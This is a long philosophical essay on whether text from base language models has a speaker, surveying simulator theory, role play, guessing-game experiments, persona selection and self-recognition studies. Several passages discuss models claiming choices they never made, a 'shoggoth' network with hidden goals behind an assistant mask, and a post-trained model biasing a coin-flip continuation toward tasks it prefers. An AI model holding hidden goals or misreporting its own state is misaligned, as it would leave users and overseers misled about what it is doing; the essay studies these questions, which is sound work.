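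Greenblatt's main objection to janus's vocabulary is that it suggests a single simulated author. He argues that a model's predictions reflect a mixture over all the authors who might have written the text so far. His example is a prompt that opens like a newspaper story from New York, in which someone has spotted the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From some quick samples, Greenblatt judged that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Many more tokens might settle that the source was The Onion but leave open which of its writers was responsible and when the piece appeared. A commenter replied that "simulators" had always meant a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text grows. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of janus, but complained that people don't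 normally use the word "simulation" that way.

An implied author doesn't need a name, since readers of The Onion often don't know who wrote a piece either. The other 10% is more of a problem because, if some of it belongs to sincere reporters, the text so far doesn't settle whether its author is joking. Grice's analysis, however, requires someone who intends the reader to believe something in particular. Further tokens may settle which author the text suggests, but that author still wouldn't exist outside the text.

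### Simulated rain and simulated sums

A character could perhaps be a speaker despite being a simulacrum, but the philosopher John Searle gave a well-known reason to doubt it, which Lee quotes in *Simulation vs. The Real Thing*. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he also held that he would not come to understand Chinese just by following a program that simulated a Chinese speaker's behaviour.

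A computer that multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 391 has really multiplied them. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, makes this point about multiplication and chess, and argues that the same is true of conversation. He takes a conversation to consist of such things as addressing someone, responding to what the other party has said and changing the direction of the exchange. A conversational system can take part in one because an objection changes what it produces next, whereas a book's text stays the same.

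The two examples differ because, as the philosopher Jack Copeland observed, there are two kinds of simulation. Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* summarises his distinction. Some simulations lack essential features of the original, while others are exactly like the original except that they came about in an unusual way. Simulated rain is the first kind, because it lacks water. Multiplication needs only the right relations between numbers, so it makes no difference whether a clerk or a computer does it. We can't work out from the storm example alone which kind simulated speech is. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, thinks the example is useful only as a reminder that a simulation doesn't automatically inherit every property of its target.

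Much speech is like the sum. If a character gives a valid argument, the argument is valid, and a reader can protect real hives by following the bee page. A promise is more like rain, because it has to bind somebody. Denis accepts this, writing that a model can produce a justification or admit an error in words without being a subject who bears responsibility for those commitments. He treats this as a separate matter from whether the conversation is real. But a speaker, in the sense used here, has to answer for the words, so one could accept everything Denis says about conversation and still deny that the model's side of it has a speaker.

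Whether a simulated author can mean something depends on what intentions are. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes Grice's requirement as especially strict, and finds strong reasons in the architecture of chatbots to deny that they have communicative intentions. If an intention requires consciousness or a living body, and the simulation supplies neither, then simulated speech lacks what makes speech mean something, as simulated rain lacks water. Functionalists think a state is an intention because of the role it plays in producing behaviour and other mental states. On their view, a simulation that reproduced that whole role would contain a real intention, just as a simulation of multiplying really multiplies.

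It is far from clear that a base model simulates writers by repeating what they did. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A network predicting the page sees each product first, so it can't repeat the writer's steps and must find the factors, which is much harder for large numbers. Yudkowsky also describes an actress who knows you well enough to guess your mistakes and act them out. She need not be as prone to error as you are.

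If this is right, the computation that produces ridgeline's reply might be quite unlike a driver's decision to defend himself, and even a functionalist couldn't assume that it contains the driver's intention. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky establishes that the training task is prediction, which doesn't settle what the trained network is. The objection is fair against his conclusion that GPTs are not simulators, but the example of the primes still shows that predicting a writer doesn't require copying the writer's reasoning. Defenders of janus can accept this. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one of them recommends treating the text as the state of the simulation and the network as the source of the rules for how it changes. On this reading, the theory doesn't imply that there is a simulated mind behind ridgeline's posts.

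The simulation need not include a mountain either. Barnes warns against reasoning as if current models simulate physics, and points out that a prompt that never occurred in training has no well-defined correct continuation. The nearest thing to one is whatever would have come next if the prompt had been in the training data. If a prompt asks for the output of an experiment too expensive for anyone to have run, the model might predict the results that somebody would have made up. Similarly, when ridgeline writes that he drove over the pass in the morning, the model need not have simulated a drive for him to remember or lie about.

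The kind of document can also override what we expect of the character. Barnes describes a prompt that introduces a blog post, gives only the title "The Future Of NLP", and asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model summarises the missing post, perhaps because it has seen many documents with text missing. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) gives examples of reviews of non-existent films in the voices of characters known for telling the truth, who might be expected to admit that they have never heard of the film. A defender of simulator theory could reply that the film exists in the world of the prompt and the character has seen it there. That is a reasonable account of the fiction, but it means that the character has seen whatever the document requires, so his testimony about films is worth very little.

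Some recent accounts give characters a more substantial existence. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) treats them as a distinct kind of entity that emerges within a conversation and is sustained jointly by a user and one or more models. It argues that attributing mental states to them helps explain and predict the conversation efficiently. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we interact with virtual entities that are tied to the memory of a conversation and have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Both accounts are about exchanges with people, but the bee page has no user to sustain its narrator. A quasi-desire to inform someone about hives also isn't obviously the intention Grice meant.

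*Fictionalism about Personas* argues instead that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, and that taking the idea of simulating them literally raises difficult conceptual questions. On this view, ridgeline says that the pass is open in the sense that Sherlock Holmes says things to Watson. *Heads or Tails* (2025) keeps the word "simulacrum" but defines it as a likeness that appears for an observer and depends on both the observer and the simulator. This definition fits badly with Grice's analysis, in which the audience is supposed to recognise an intention that the speaker already has, because ridgeline, as a likeness, would appear only when a reader took the posts to be somebody's.

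A functionalist could reject that definition and insist that ridgeline has an intention whether or not anyone reads the thread. But ridgeline would still be intending to convince marta_k, who is also a simulacrum. The driver who finds the thread online is like someone overhearing a quarrel in a play. The transcript about rainwater is a stronger case if a real person typed the question, because then the Assistant's reply has a real addressee.

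In both cases it is still hard to find anyone who is accountable for the words. Suppose the driver returns from the closed pass, adds an angry post to the thread and runs the model again. The simulated ridgeline may apologise on one run and insist on the next that the road was open. A real ridgeline could also have done either, but whatever he said, he would have been the same man who sent the driver up the mountain. In this respect simulated speech is like simulated rain, even if we assume that simulated intentions are real.

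## Can there be role play when nobody is playing the role?

When ridgeline insists that the road was dry, the easiest way to describe his post is to say that he believes it or is covering up a mistake. Prose that avoids such words is clumsy, but applying them to the network makes it sound far more like a person than it is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes role play as a solution. An actor who plays a liar isn't lying, and theatregoers can discuss the liar's motives without attributing them to the actor. Similarly, the paper suggests, we can attribute beliefs and motives to the character a model plays but not to the model.

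Their subject is the base model, although most of their examples are conversations. To turn a base model into something people can talk to, developers add a program that alternates the model's text with the user's, and a hidden dialogue prompt that describes a character and usually includes some sample conversation. The most likely continuation is then roughly what such a character would say next. The description is short, so the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it, and a user can lead the model into a role its developers never intended. For example, love triangles are common in fiction, so when a conversation begins to resemble one, the model is likely to produce a rejected lover's lines.

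### One character or many

In the simplest version of the account, the model plays a single character. Shanahan and colleagues find this useful but slightly misleading, because it suggests an actor who has studied the part beforehand. They think an improvising actor is a better comparison, because the model's character is not yet fixed when the conversation starts.

In their more careful version, the model maintains a "superposition of simulacra" instead of a single character. This is a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far, the same idea as the mixture of possible authors. The opening of the bee page fits only people with long experience of hives, but they could be of either sex and live in any country with hills. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents these people, so their account doesn't depend on finding a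 representation of a beekeeper in the activations.

Neither version gives the network a role of its own. They write that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions", and they deny that a base model has any "true authentic voice". They are arguing against people who coax threats or abuse out of a chat system and conclude that they have exposed its real nature. They reply that the threats show only that the training data include examples of people making threats. The claim that there is no authentic voice goes further than the rest of the account, because it requires that nothing of the network's own persists from one role to the next. The paper bases this claim on how models work and reports no experiment that tests it.

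### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues' best-known argument concerns a guessing game. One player thinks of an object, and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. Suppose a person asks a chat system to think of an object, and it replies that it has one. A human player who gave that reply would have an object in mind that determines all her answers. They argue that the system has no object in mind and just generates answers that fit its earlier ones.

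Imagine that after six questions only three objects still fit. If the guesser gave up now, the network would name a piano with probability 0.4, a canoe with probability 0.3 and a dinghy with probability 0.3. She does give up, and the system reveals that it was thinking of a canoe. Some interfaces let her generate that last reply again from exactly the same text. The probability that two such replies name different objects is

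1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66

so she will probably catch it out within a few attempts. Nothing differs between the attempts except the random draw. If the system had settled on the canoe when it announced that it had an object, every reveal should name the canoe, unless something went wrong in the reporting.

Getting the same object every time would not prove the opposite. A network might give "piano" a very high probability whenever anyone asks it for an object, or the program might always pick the most likely token, in which case the reveal can't vary.

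A varying reveal also doesn't prove that nobody is speaking. A person can cheat at this game by never choosing an object and keeping her answers consistent. If her friend asked for the reveal on two different evenings, she might well name two different things. She is still a speaker, and a dishonest one, because she said she had thought of something when she hadn't. The varying reveal shows that the earlier answers weren't based on a choice of the canoe. Whether anyone meant those answers depends on the system's intentions, if it had any, in giving them.

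In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the game on chat models. One model secretly picked one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and another model asked the questions. After each answer, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so that question never appeared in the original. In nearly every game, the reported choice changed at least once. GPT-4o's reported choice changed at 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things, although a judging model found no contradictions in its answers.

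This differs from regenerating a single reveal. Luo and colleagues switched off the randomness for most of the models, so asking twice at the same point should have produced the same choice, but the choice changed as the conversation grew. The three objects show how this can happen. A model that always takes the most likely token would at first name the piano. But if the guesser asks "Is it a boat?", the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.6, because the canoe and the dinghy are together more likely than the piano. The model therefore answers yes, which rules out the piano.

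The probe measures what a model would reveal at each point, so it can't distinguish a choice that the model lost from one that it never made. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the model never made one. A human player answers by thinking of her object, and seldom needs to check an answer against the earlier ones. A model with no stored choice has to make each answer consistent with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. It may eventually agree both that the object is heavier than an elephant and that it is lighter than a cat.

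Models playing hangman sometimes write that they have no word in mind. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes that it has thought of a seven-letter word and confirms that the word contains an A. When the user asks it to be completely honest, it replies that it has no specific word stored. This reply agrees with the other evidence but adds little to it, because people have written so much about the limits of language models that such a reply is likely whether or not it is true.

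*Lying to Win* (2026) uses the game to look for deception, splitting it into parallel copies once the answers have narrowed the list of objects. Deception is hard to define here because, if the model never settled on an object, "No, it isn't the canoe" can't misreport its choice. In that case, the false statement was the model's earlier claim that it had chosen one.

Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that commitment is fairly easy to add. The model could record an object in notes hidden from the user, or write it in coded form in the visible conversation. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) proposes such a fix for Bulls and Cows, a game about guessing a hidden number. The assistant commits to a number, scores the guesses and finally reveals it. Training can also help. After Luo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its choice close to the one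 it first reported, the choice changed at 14% of turns instead of 37%.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's internal state often fixes its eventual answer to a question before the model begins to write it, even when the answer is wrong. The guessing games therefore show that announcing a choice doesn't create one, but not that predicting tokens rules out commitment. Luo and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but a base model has no better way to store an unstated choice, since only the text and what the network can recompute from it carry over from one step to the next.

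Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to sort false statements. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when they are regenerated. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions, as a well-informed person in 2018 would have done. The researchers describe this as playing a character who is honestly mistaken. A dishonest car dealer's answers may also stay nearly the same. But he has to hide a car's age from a buyer who knows only its mileage, and its mileage from a buyer who knows only its age, so an investigator can expose him by posing as each buyer in turn. These tests classify characters, so if ridgeline wrote the same reply in ten runs out of ten, we would know that the thread makes one kind of ridgeline much more likely than others, but not that anybody is playing him.

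### Pretending without a pretender

Role play is intentional. A boy who limps because his foot hurts isn't playing a role, even if he looks exactly like his sister, who is limping because she is pretending to be a pirate. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model has intentions, but they describe its conversation as "role-play all the way down". An actor's role play does not go all the way down, because she speaks in her own voice after the show.

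They present role play as a metaphor. If we use the metaphor only to talk about a character's beliefs, it doesn't need a player, but then we can't use it to determine who is speaking. An actor who speaks as Macbeth knows the difference between herself and Macbeth and sets out to act him. To say that the network speaks as ridgeline in the same way, we would need someone who does this with ridgeline, and they withdraw that part of the comparison.

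Philosophers disagree about whether fiction requires someone to pretend. John Searle argued in 1975 that it does. A novelist who writes that it rained in Dublin that morning is pretending to assert it, without trying to deceive anyone. Conventions she shares with her readers suspend the usual requirement that she believe what she says and have evidence for it. In a first-person story, the author pretends to be someone making assertions, as Arthur Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson. Searle held that nobody can pretend without intending to, and that the author's intentions make a text fiction, whatever its wording, so two identical pages could be a memoir and a short story.

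On Searle's account, if the network has no intentions, the bee page is neither of these, and it isn't a lie either. Someone who published the page as a short story might supply the missing pretence, but until then it only looks like one or the other.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) explains the philosopher Kendall Walton's view that something is fictional if the players of some game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. A prop is an object that helps determine what they should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a stabbing, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Walton extended this to writing with the example of cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. Readers who know that nobody wrote it can still laugh or feel suspense, and he saw no good reason to deny that it functions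 as a story.

Walton's account, unlike Searle's, works without a performer. But make-believe still requires somebody to play, so there was no game before anyone found the rock. Playing the game also doesn't make the rock a speaker. The story may have a narrator who vouches for every word, but he exists only within the game, and nobody outside it is responsible for the story.

### Readers who do the pretending

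Mallory applies Walton's idea to every program designed to generate speech or text, including base models. He accepts the widespread view that such text is literally meaningless because nobody produced it with the right intentions and the program isn't following linguistic conventions. But he thinks the text is "fictionally meaningful", because users imagine the program is a character talking to them. Only the users need to pretend, so his account applies even though the program can't.

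Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by repeating what people told it and asking how they felt about it. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that even a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was imagining the program was intelligent, which she could rationally do while believing that it wasn't. It would have been irrational to believe both.

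Make-believe can also convey facts, which matters because people learn things from these programs. Mallory takes an example from Walton, the statement that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot. We understand it by imagining that Italy is a boot, and we learn where a real town is. In the same way, a reader could get sound advice about damp hives from a beekeeper she only imagines.

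This works well for someone who knows what she is reading. But the driver who finds ridgeline's post isn't playing a game. He thinks the post is real and sets off up the mountain. Mallory can accept this, since he claims only that users need not be deluded and admits that some are. Still, the driver's mistake may be more common with base models than with chatbots, because a base model's text can pass for an ordinary web page and has no chat window around it to show where it came from. Mallory's account explains only what such readers could have been doing instead.

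Ruyant reaches a similar conclusion in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that a language model is a model of a class of appropriate texts. The developers set the standard for what is appropriate through their choice of data and through later training. If a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents the English word "planet", not a kind of astronomical object. When someone generates a page, the model supplies a fictitious member of the class, which serves as a prop for the user's imagination.

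For Ruyant, the text itself is imaginary, whatever it is about. A novelist's beekeeper is an invented person in a real novel, but the bee page would be an invented web page, like a newspaper that a character reads in a film. This helps explain why accurate advice about hives doesn't give the page a speaker, just as a correct forecast in the prop newspaper wouldn't mean that the film studio had forecast the weather.

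Ruyant thinks an imaginary text can become a real one, much as a bridge that engineers first imagine with a model can later be built. A generated essay is imaginary until a student adopts it by handing it in, which makes the student the author responsible for it. In Ruyant's view, reading the raw output as a direct statement about the world is a misuse of the language model, like using a map of Lisbon to find your way around Brussels.

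Ruyant's argument relies heavily on post-training, where developers impose most of their standards. With a base model, they have done little more than clean the data, for instance by removing duplicates and pages too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia. "Appropriate" then means little more than "typical of the text they kept", but the point about invented documents doesn't depend on a stricter standard. The comparison with the map seems too harsh, though. A map of Lisbon would help someone get around Brussels only by luck, but a base model was trained on text by people who kept bees, so people who follow its advice about hives will often do well.

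### The part of the Assistant

Role play seems to fit the transcript about rainwater best, since a real person may be typing the User's questions and the model appears to have a single part. But the program around the model creates this division of parts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes making an assistant by prompting alone, with fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, that two of the researchers wrote ad hoc. When the model finishes a reply, it begins the human's next turn by generating the label that introduces it, and the program stops it there.

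It seems better to say that the interface assigns the Assistant's part to the network, and that the network applies the same rule to both labels, than to say that the network plays the Assistant because it writes the Assistant's lines. If writing those lines made it a player of the Assistant, then writing the User's lines would make it a player of the User. The person who typed the question about rainwater would then share her part with the network, which would write her lines as soon as the program allowed.

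The prompt also gives very little detail about the character. It opens with a short paragraph about an AI that tries to be helpful, polite and honest, according to the full text that the GitHub user jareddk posted as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The conversations that follow cover topics such as salting spaghetti water and a tingling left hand. When someone asks about an election in Bangladesh in 1996, the Assistant says that its memory is "a bit hazy". Two researchers made up that line for a character, so it didn't describe anyone's actual memory, and the model then had to continue as whoever might have said it. The prompt has no information about who built the Assistant or whether it remembers people from one conversation to the next.

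The long essay *the void*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025), is about this thinness. A base model that continues a letter by a Victorian clergyman can draw on thousands of real letters by clergymen. But the training data originally contained no transcripts of the helpful AI that the Assistant prompt described, so the model had to fill in the character from that sketch. Later models could draw on what people had since written about language models. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist suggests that most, perhaps all, of the noticeable traits of today's assistants come either from early human choices or from models filling in what nobody had specified.

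Askell and colleagues found that prompted models filled in behaviour their prompt had not shown. None of the sample conversations in the prompt showed the Assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues also worried that a model would imitate an honest-seeming expert without being honest about itself, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. The character might well be able to book flights, but the network on its own can only continue the text, so what the Assistant says about itself need not be true of the network.

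The assistant character can vary widely when the prompt gives almost no detail. *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* prompted the DeepSeek v3.1 base model with a single line announcing a conversation between a human and one of three assistants, GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5, and generated 50 continuations for each. Many were incoherent, and some turned into stories or research papers. In the coherent ones, the model usually began by making up more details about the assistant. One GPT-5 said that it had no feelings, another was excited to simulate human emotions, and a third, in a conversation supposedly held in Boston in 2017, said that it was conscious. In a few conversations, the "human" was clearly another AI. The author picked out the most striking conversations, so they show the range of assistants but not how common each kind is.

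Without a preamble, the character is unlikely to be an AI. Ruyant observes that a model given only "I am" will usually continue with a human character, since that is what normally follows those words in the training data.

One commenter on *the void* proposed training a model to play Abraham Lincoln instead of an assistant, because its lines could then be compared with everything Lincoln wrote. If the model had Lincoln defend slavery, a historian could explain why that was wrong about him. If the rainwater Assistant recommended drinking from the barrel, a chemist could correct the advice, but the prompt would be the only evidence that the Assistant would never have said it.

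## Is there any sign that the network itself is speaking?

The characters in a base model's text, including the Assistant, come from the prompt and from what the training data make likely. If the network had something of its own to say, it would have to show in some other way. Looking for it is like looking for traces of a translator. If the heroines of a Polish, a Danish and a Greek novel all say "rather" often in the same translator's English versions, the habit is probably the translator's. But if all three translations argue against the death penalty and none of the originals does, the translator is expressing her own view.

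A preference, belief or style would be evidence that the network itself is speaking if it persisted across otherwise unrelated documents and shifted the text away from what each document makes likely. Either feature alone is weak evidence. Tea may appear in a thousand generated British diaries because British diarists drink it, and one odd sentence may just be a bad prediction. Even a trait with both features might only be a habit, like a translator's frequent use of "rather", which identifies her without expressing anything she wants to say.

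Shanahan and colleagues claim that a base model has no voice of its own. This is hard to test because there is usually no original to compare the text with. For example, nobody knows how likely "closed" really is as the next word of ridgeline's post.

### A coin that should be fair

A coin toss avoids this difficulty because a fair coin is known to land heads half the time. Marks and colleagues wrote a prompt in which a human tells an AI that a coin flip will decide its task. The AI must calculate the probability that two dice add up to seven if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible if it lands tails. The human says he is flipping the coin, and the prompt stops after "it came up", so the next word is still part of the human's report of how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of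 the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

The full experiment had 50 prompts. Marks and colleagues took five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and five that it dislikes, according to Anthropic's published assessment of the model, and paired each liked task with each disliked one. Every pair appeared twice, with the liked task on heads in one prompt and on tails in the other, because a network might simply favour the word "heads". If it gave "heads" 60% every time, the liked task would get 60% in one prompt and 40% in the other, an average of 50%. They also rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one, so 88% against 1% becomes about 99% against 1%.

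Across the prompts, the post-trained model gave the liked task a much higher probability, while the base model it was built from typically gave each option about half.

This is evidence against a hidden speaker in the base model. The prompt makes both outcomes equally likely, so a speaker that cared which task came up could have biased the coin flip with a single word, and the base model didn't. But the preferences tested were the post-trained model's. A base model with a different preference, say for shipwrecks over weddings, would also have given each side a probability of one half.

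A tilted coin wouldn't have settled whether the network itself is speaking either. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for the tilt in the post-trained model. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, including the human's lines. Only the first explanation makes the network itself a plausible speaker.

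### From operating system to shoggoth

These explanations are part of a wider disagreement about what, if anything, lies behind the characters. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. They leave open whether all of the product's goals belong to the Assistant.

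On the operating-system view, the network runs characters much as a computer runs programs, and has no goals of its own. On the shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster, the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The router view lies in between: post-training might produce a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which could serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

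There is less to disagree about before post-training. The router doesn't exist yet, and Marks and colleagues note that people typically treat a base model as an operating system. They allow that a base model might write an actor who plays the Assistant, but the actor would be another character. In a footnote, they set aside an extreme view in which the base model is already an agent that uses a predictor for its own ends, with prediction as its mask.

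The extreme view is hard to refute, because an agent that always predicted faithfully would produce the same text as a mere predictor. Greenblatt's example of the extra token also showed that the training penalty can't rule out strange behaviour in generated text. But the penalty gives no reason to expect an agent either. Networks can learn to pursue goals from scratch when developers train them to win at games such as Go, as Marks and colleagues point out, but pretraining has no game to win. The extreme view also predicts nothing unless its proponents name a document in which the agent would stop predicting faithfully. The coin prompts gave an easy opportunity to any agent that objected to helping poison a city.

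### Leanings and fingerprints

A better test would start from the base model's own preferences, but asking for them doesn't work. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice questions about values and counted the option number each model made most probable as its answer. In every set of questions, the models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of its content. The paper does not treat these answers as value preferences, since the models had no training in answering in that format.

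Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a leaning that does concern content. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them. The pretrained version of Llama 3.2 3B ranked words about individual achievement, like "success", higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked words about relationships, like "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, so the difference isn't just that Llama uses achievement words more often.

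This looks more like an opinion than always choosing the first option does. However, the comparison is between two networks, and neither ranking is the correct one. If Llama's training data contained more people who value success, its preference could be an accurate prediction. The prompts were also all variations on one question. A coin toss would again be a more informative test, for instance one that decides whether a character wins a promotion or makes up with her sister. If Llama favoured the promotion in romances, obituaries and ghost stories alike, the training data would be a less convincing explanation.

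Text written by a base model also carries signs of which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had four base models of similar size write texts from web-page prompts, then trained a classifier to identify which model had written each one. It was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the four models had learned exactly the same distribution, the classifier could not have beaten chance. Shuffling the words in models' responses lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that much of the difference lies in how often each model uses particular words.

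The style that most readers recognise as AI writing comes mainly from post-training, though. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base and post-trained versions of the same models continued the same human-written openings. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. But the base models' continuations shared fewer word-for-word passages with a large collection of human writing than the original human continuations did.

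Other detectors do much better on base models. The one in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), which measures how the predictability of a text varies, was 97.33% accurate on the base version of OLMo-3-7B. It may partly be detecting the effects of the sampling settings, which varied across the texts. Whoever runs the program chooses these settings, some of which make a model pick its most likely words more often.

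These fingerprints are biases, like the translator's "rather". They can show which network produced a page, but they don't favour any outcome on it. A bias can concern content as well as style, and the leaning Christian and colleagues reported may be only a bias. A voice would pursue an outcome by different means in different documents. A translator who opposes the death penalty might soften the judge in one novel and make the hangman drunk in another. If a network raised the probability of "success" by a similar amount wherever the word could fit, that would not be evidence of a voice.

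### Recognising its own text

A speaker can also normally tell her own words from other people's, at least while she is saying them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that pretraining gives a network no reason to learn this, since the network's outputs never affect its next input.

G. and Lindsey tested whether a model recognizes its own text by measuring the entropy of its predictions, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. They gave the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B answers to 20 prompts, some written by it and some by four other models. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. The base version showed no such gap on the same answers, but it hadn't written them. A second experiment avoided this problem by taking versions of OLMo-3-32B from different stages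 of training and giving each one text it had generated itself. The base version showed essentially no gap, but one appeared after the first stage of post-training.

They also gave both versions of Llama open invitations such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and generated 50 replies to each. The post-trained model kept returning to a few topics, while the base model's topics varied much more. As with the canoe in the guessing game, a topic that the network had settled on before the first token should have come up in every reply, so the base model apparently had no preferred topic.

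People sometimes fail to recognise their own old letters, so a lack of recognition doesn't prove that nobody wrote them. Recognition in post-trained models is also rather imprecise. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the post-trained Llama whether it had written certain one-sentence summaries, and it answered yes about as confidently for the base model's summaries as for its own. G. concludes that if the model has a self at all, it is the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

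### Helpful people and hidden beliefs

If the Assistant were already present in a base model, the network might have a character of its own before anyone trained it to have one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether it is present in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the average activations of post-trained models answering questions as the default Assistant and as a wide range of other characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted the other characters' average from the Assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

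They then added this direction to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", the models more often wrote that they were friendly or kind. Lu and colleagues infer that the direction comes mainly from helpful human characters that base models can already write, and that its association with being an AI comes later.

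The base models therefore contain what is needed to form an Assistant, but the experimenters had to push them towards it, and the resulting character was the kind of person who might work in a clinic.

A network might also keep track of what is true while its characters say something else. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted the false claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, on a scale where typical falsehoods score 0 and typical truths score 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers given in character, the model identified itself as the figure more than 98% of the time, but the score for falsehoods the figure believed rose by only 0.05.

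All the models had already gone through post-training, and what Sturgeon and colleagues call the "base-model probe" is a probe of the post-trained model before it took on a persona. The study therefore doesn't show that a base model keeps its own opinion about the aether while writing as Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

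A base model might well keep a similar record, because predicting how marta_k will correct ridgeline requires accurate information about the road. That would be a reason to credit the network with something like knowledge, but it would not make the network a speaker, because the text would still be whatever ridgeline would write. To speak, the network would have to use its record to tell a reader something, for example by having ridgeline admit his mistake in threads where he never would.

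### Text that says a machine wrote it

Base models do sometimes write that they are language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports that GPT-3 would occasionally get stuck repeating a sentence and then add, "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model". This was true, and GPT-3 wrote it because its training data included web pages about its predecessor, GPT-2, which often got stuck in the same way. A page that keeps repeating one sentence is therefore quite likely to be about a language model, and a remark explaining the repetition is a likely way for it to continue. In another sample, a run of lines containing only the word "and" ended with the announcement of an essay on how to use GPT-2, which is also a language model but not the one that was producing the text.

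Characters can reach similar conclusions. If a woman in a Victorian story takes out a cell phone, one explanation is that the story is set in a dream or a simulation, so the characters may start to wonder whether they are in one. The most striking examples come from janus, who generated many continuations at each point and kept the best.

Suppose someone types one of GPT-3's loops by hand and uses it as a prompt. The network gets the same tokens as before and computes the same probabilities, so it is just as likely to add that a language model produced the text. The remark depends on the loop's text, regardless of who produced it. A woman might also claim a perfect forgery of her handwriting, but she would be recognising features of her own writing, whereas GPT-3's remark relied on what people had written about a different model.

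*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher John Perry to explain what is missing from a network's statements about itself. A man in a supermarket follows a trail of sugar, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. Before then, he believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he didn't believe "I am making a mess", even though he was that shopper. Similarly, a network could produce a true statement about a certain language model without identifying itself as that model.

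A true description can appear on the thing it describes without being self-reference. A carton may carry the words "This carton is made of recycled board", but the manufacturer is the one telling us. Nobody at OpenAI wrote GPT-3's remark, so the company doesn't correspond to the manufacturer here. For the remark to be self-reference, the network would have to be using the words to refer to itself. Whether it does is part of what we are trying to find out, so even an accurate self-description can't establish that there is a speaker.

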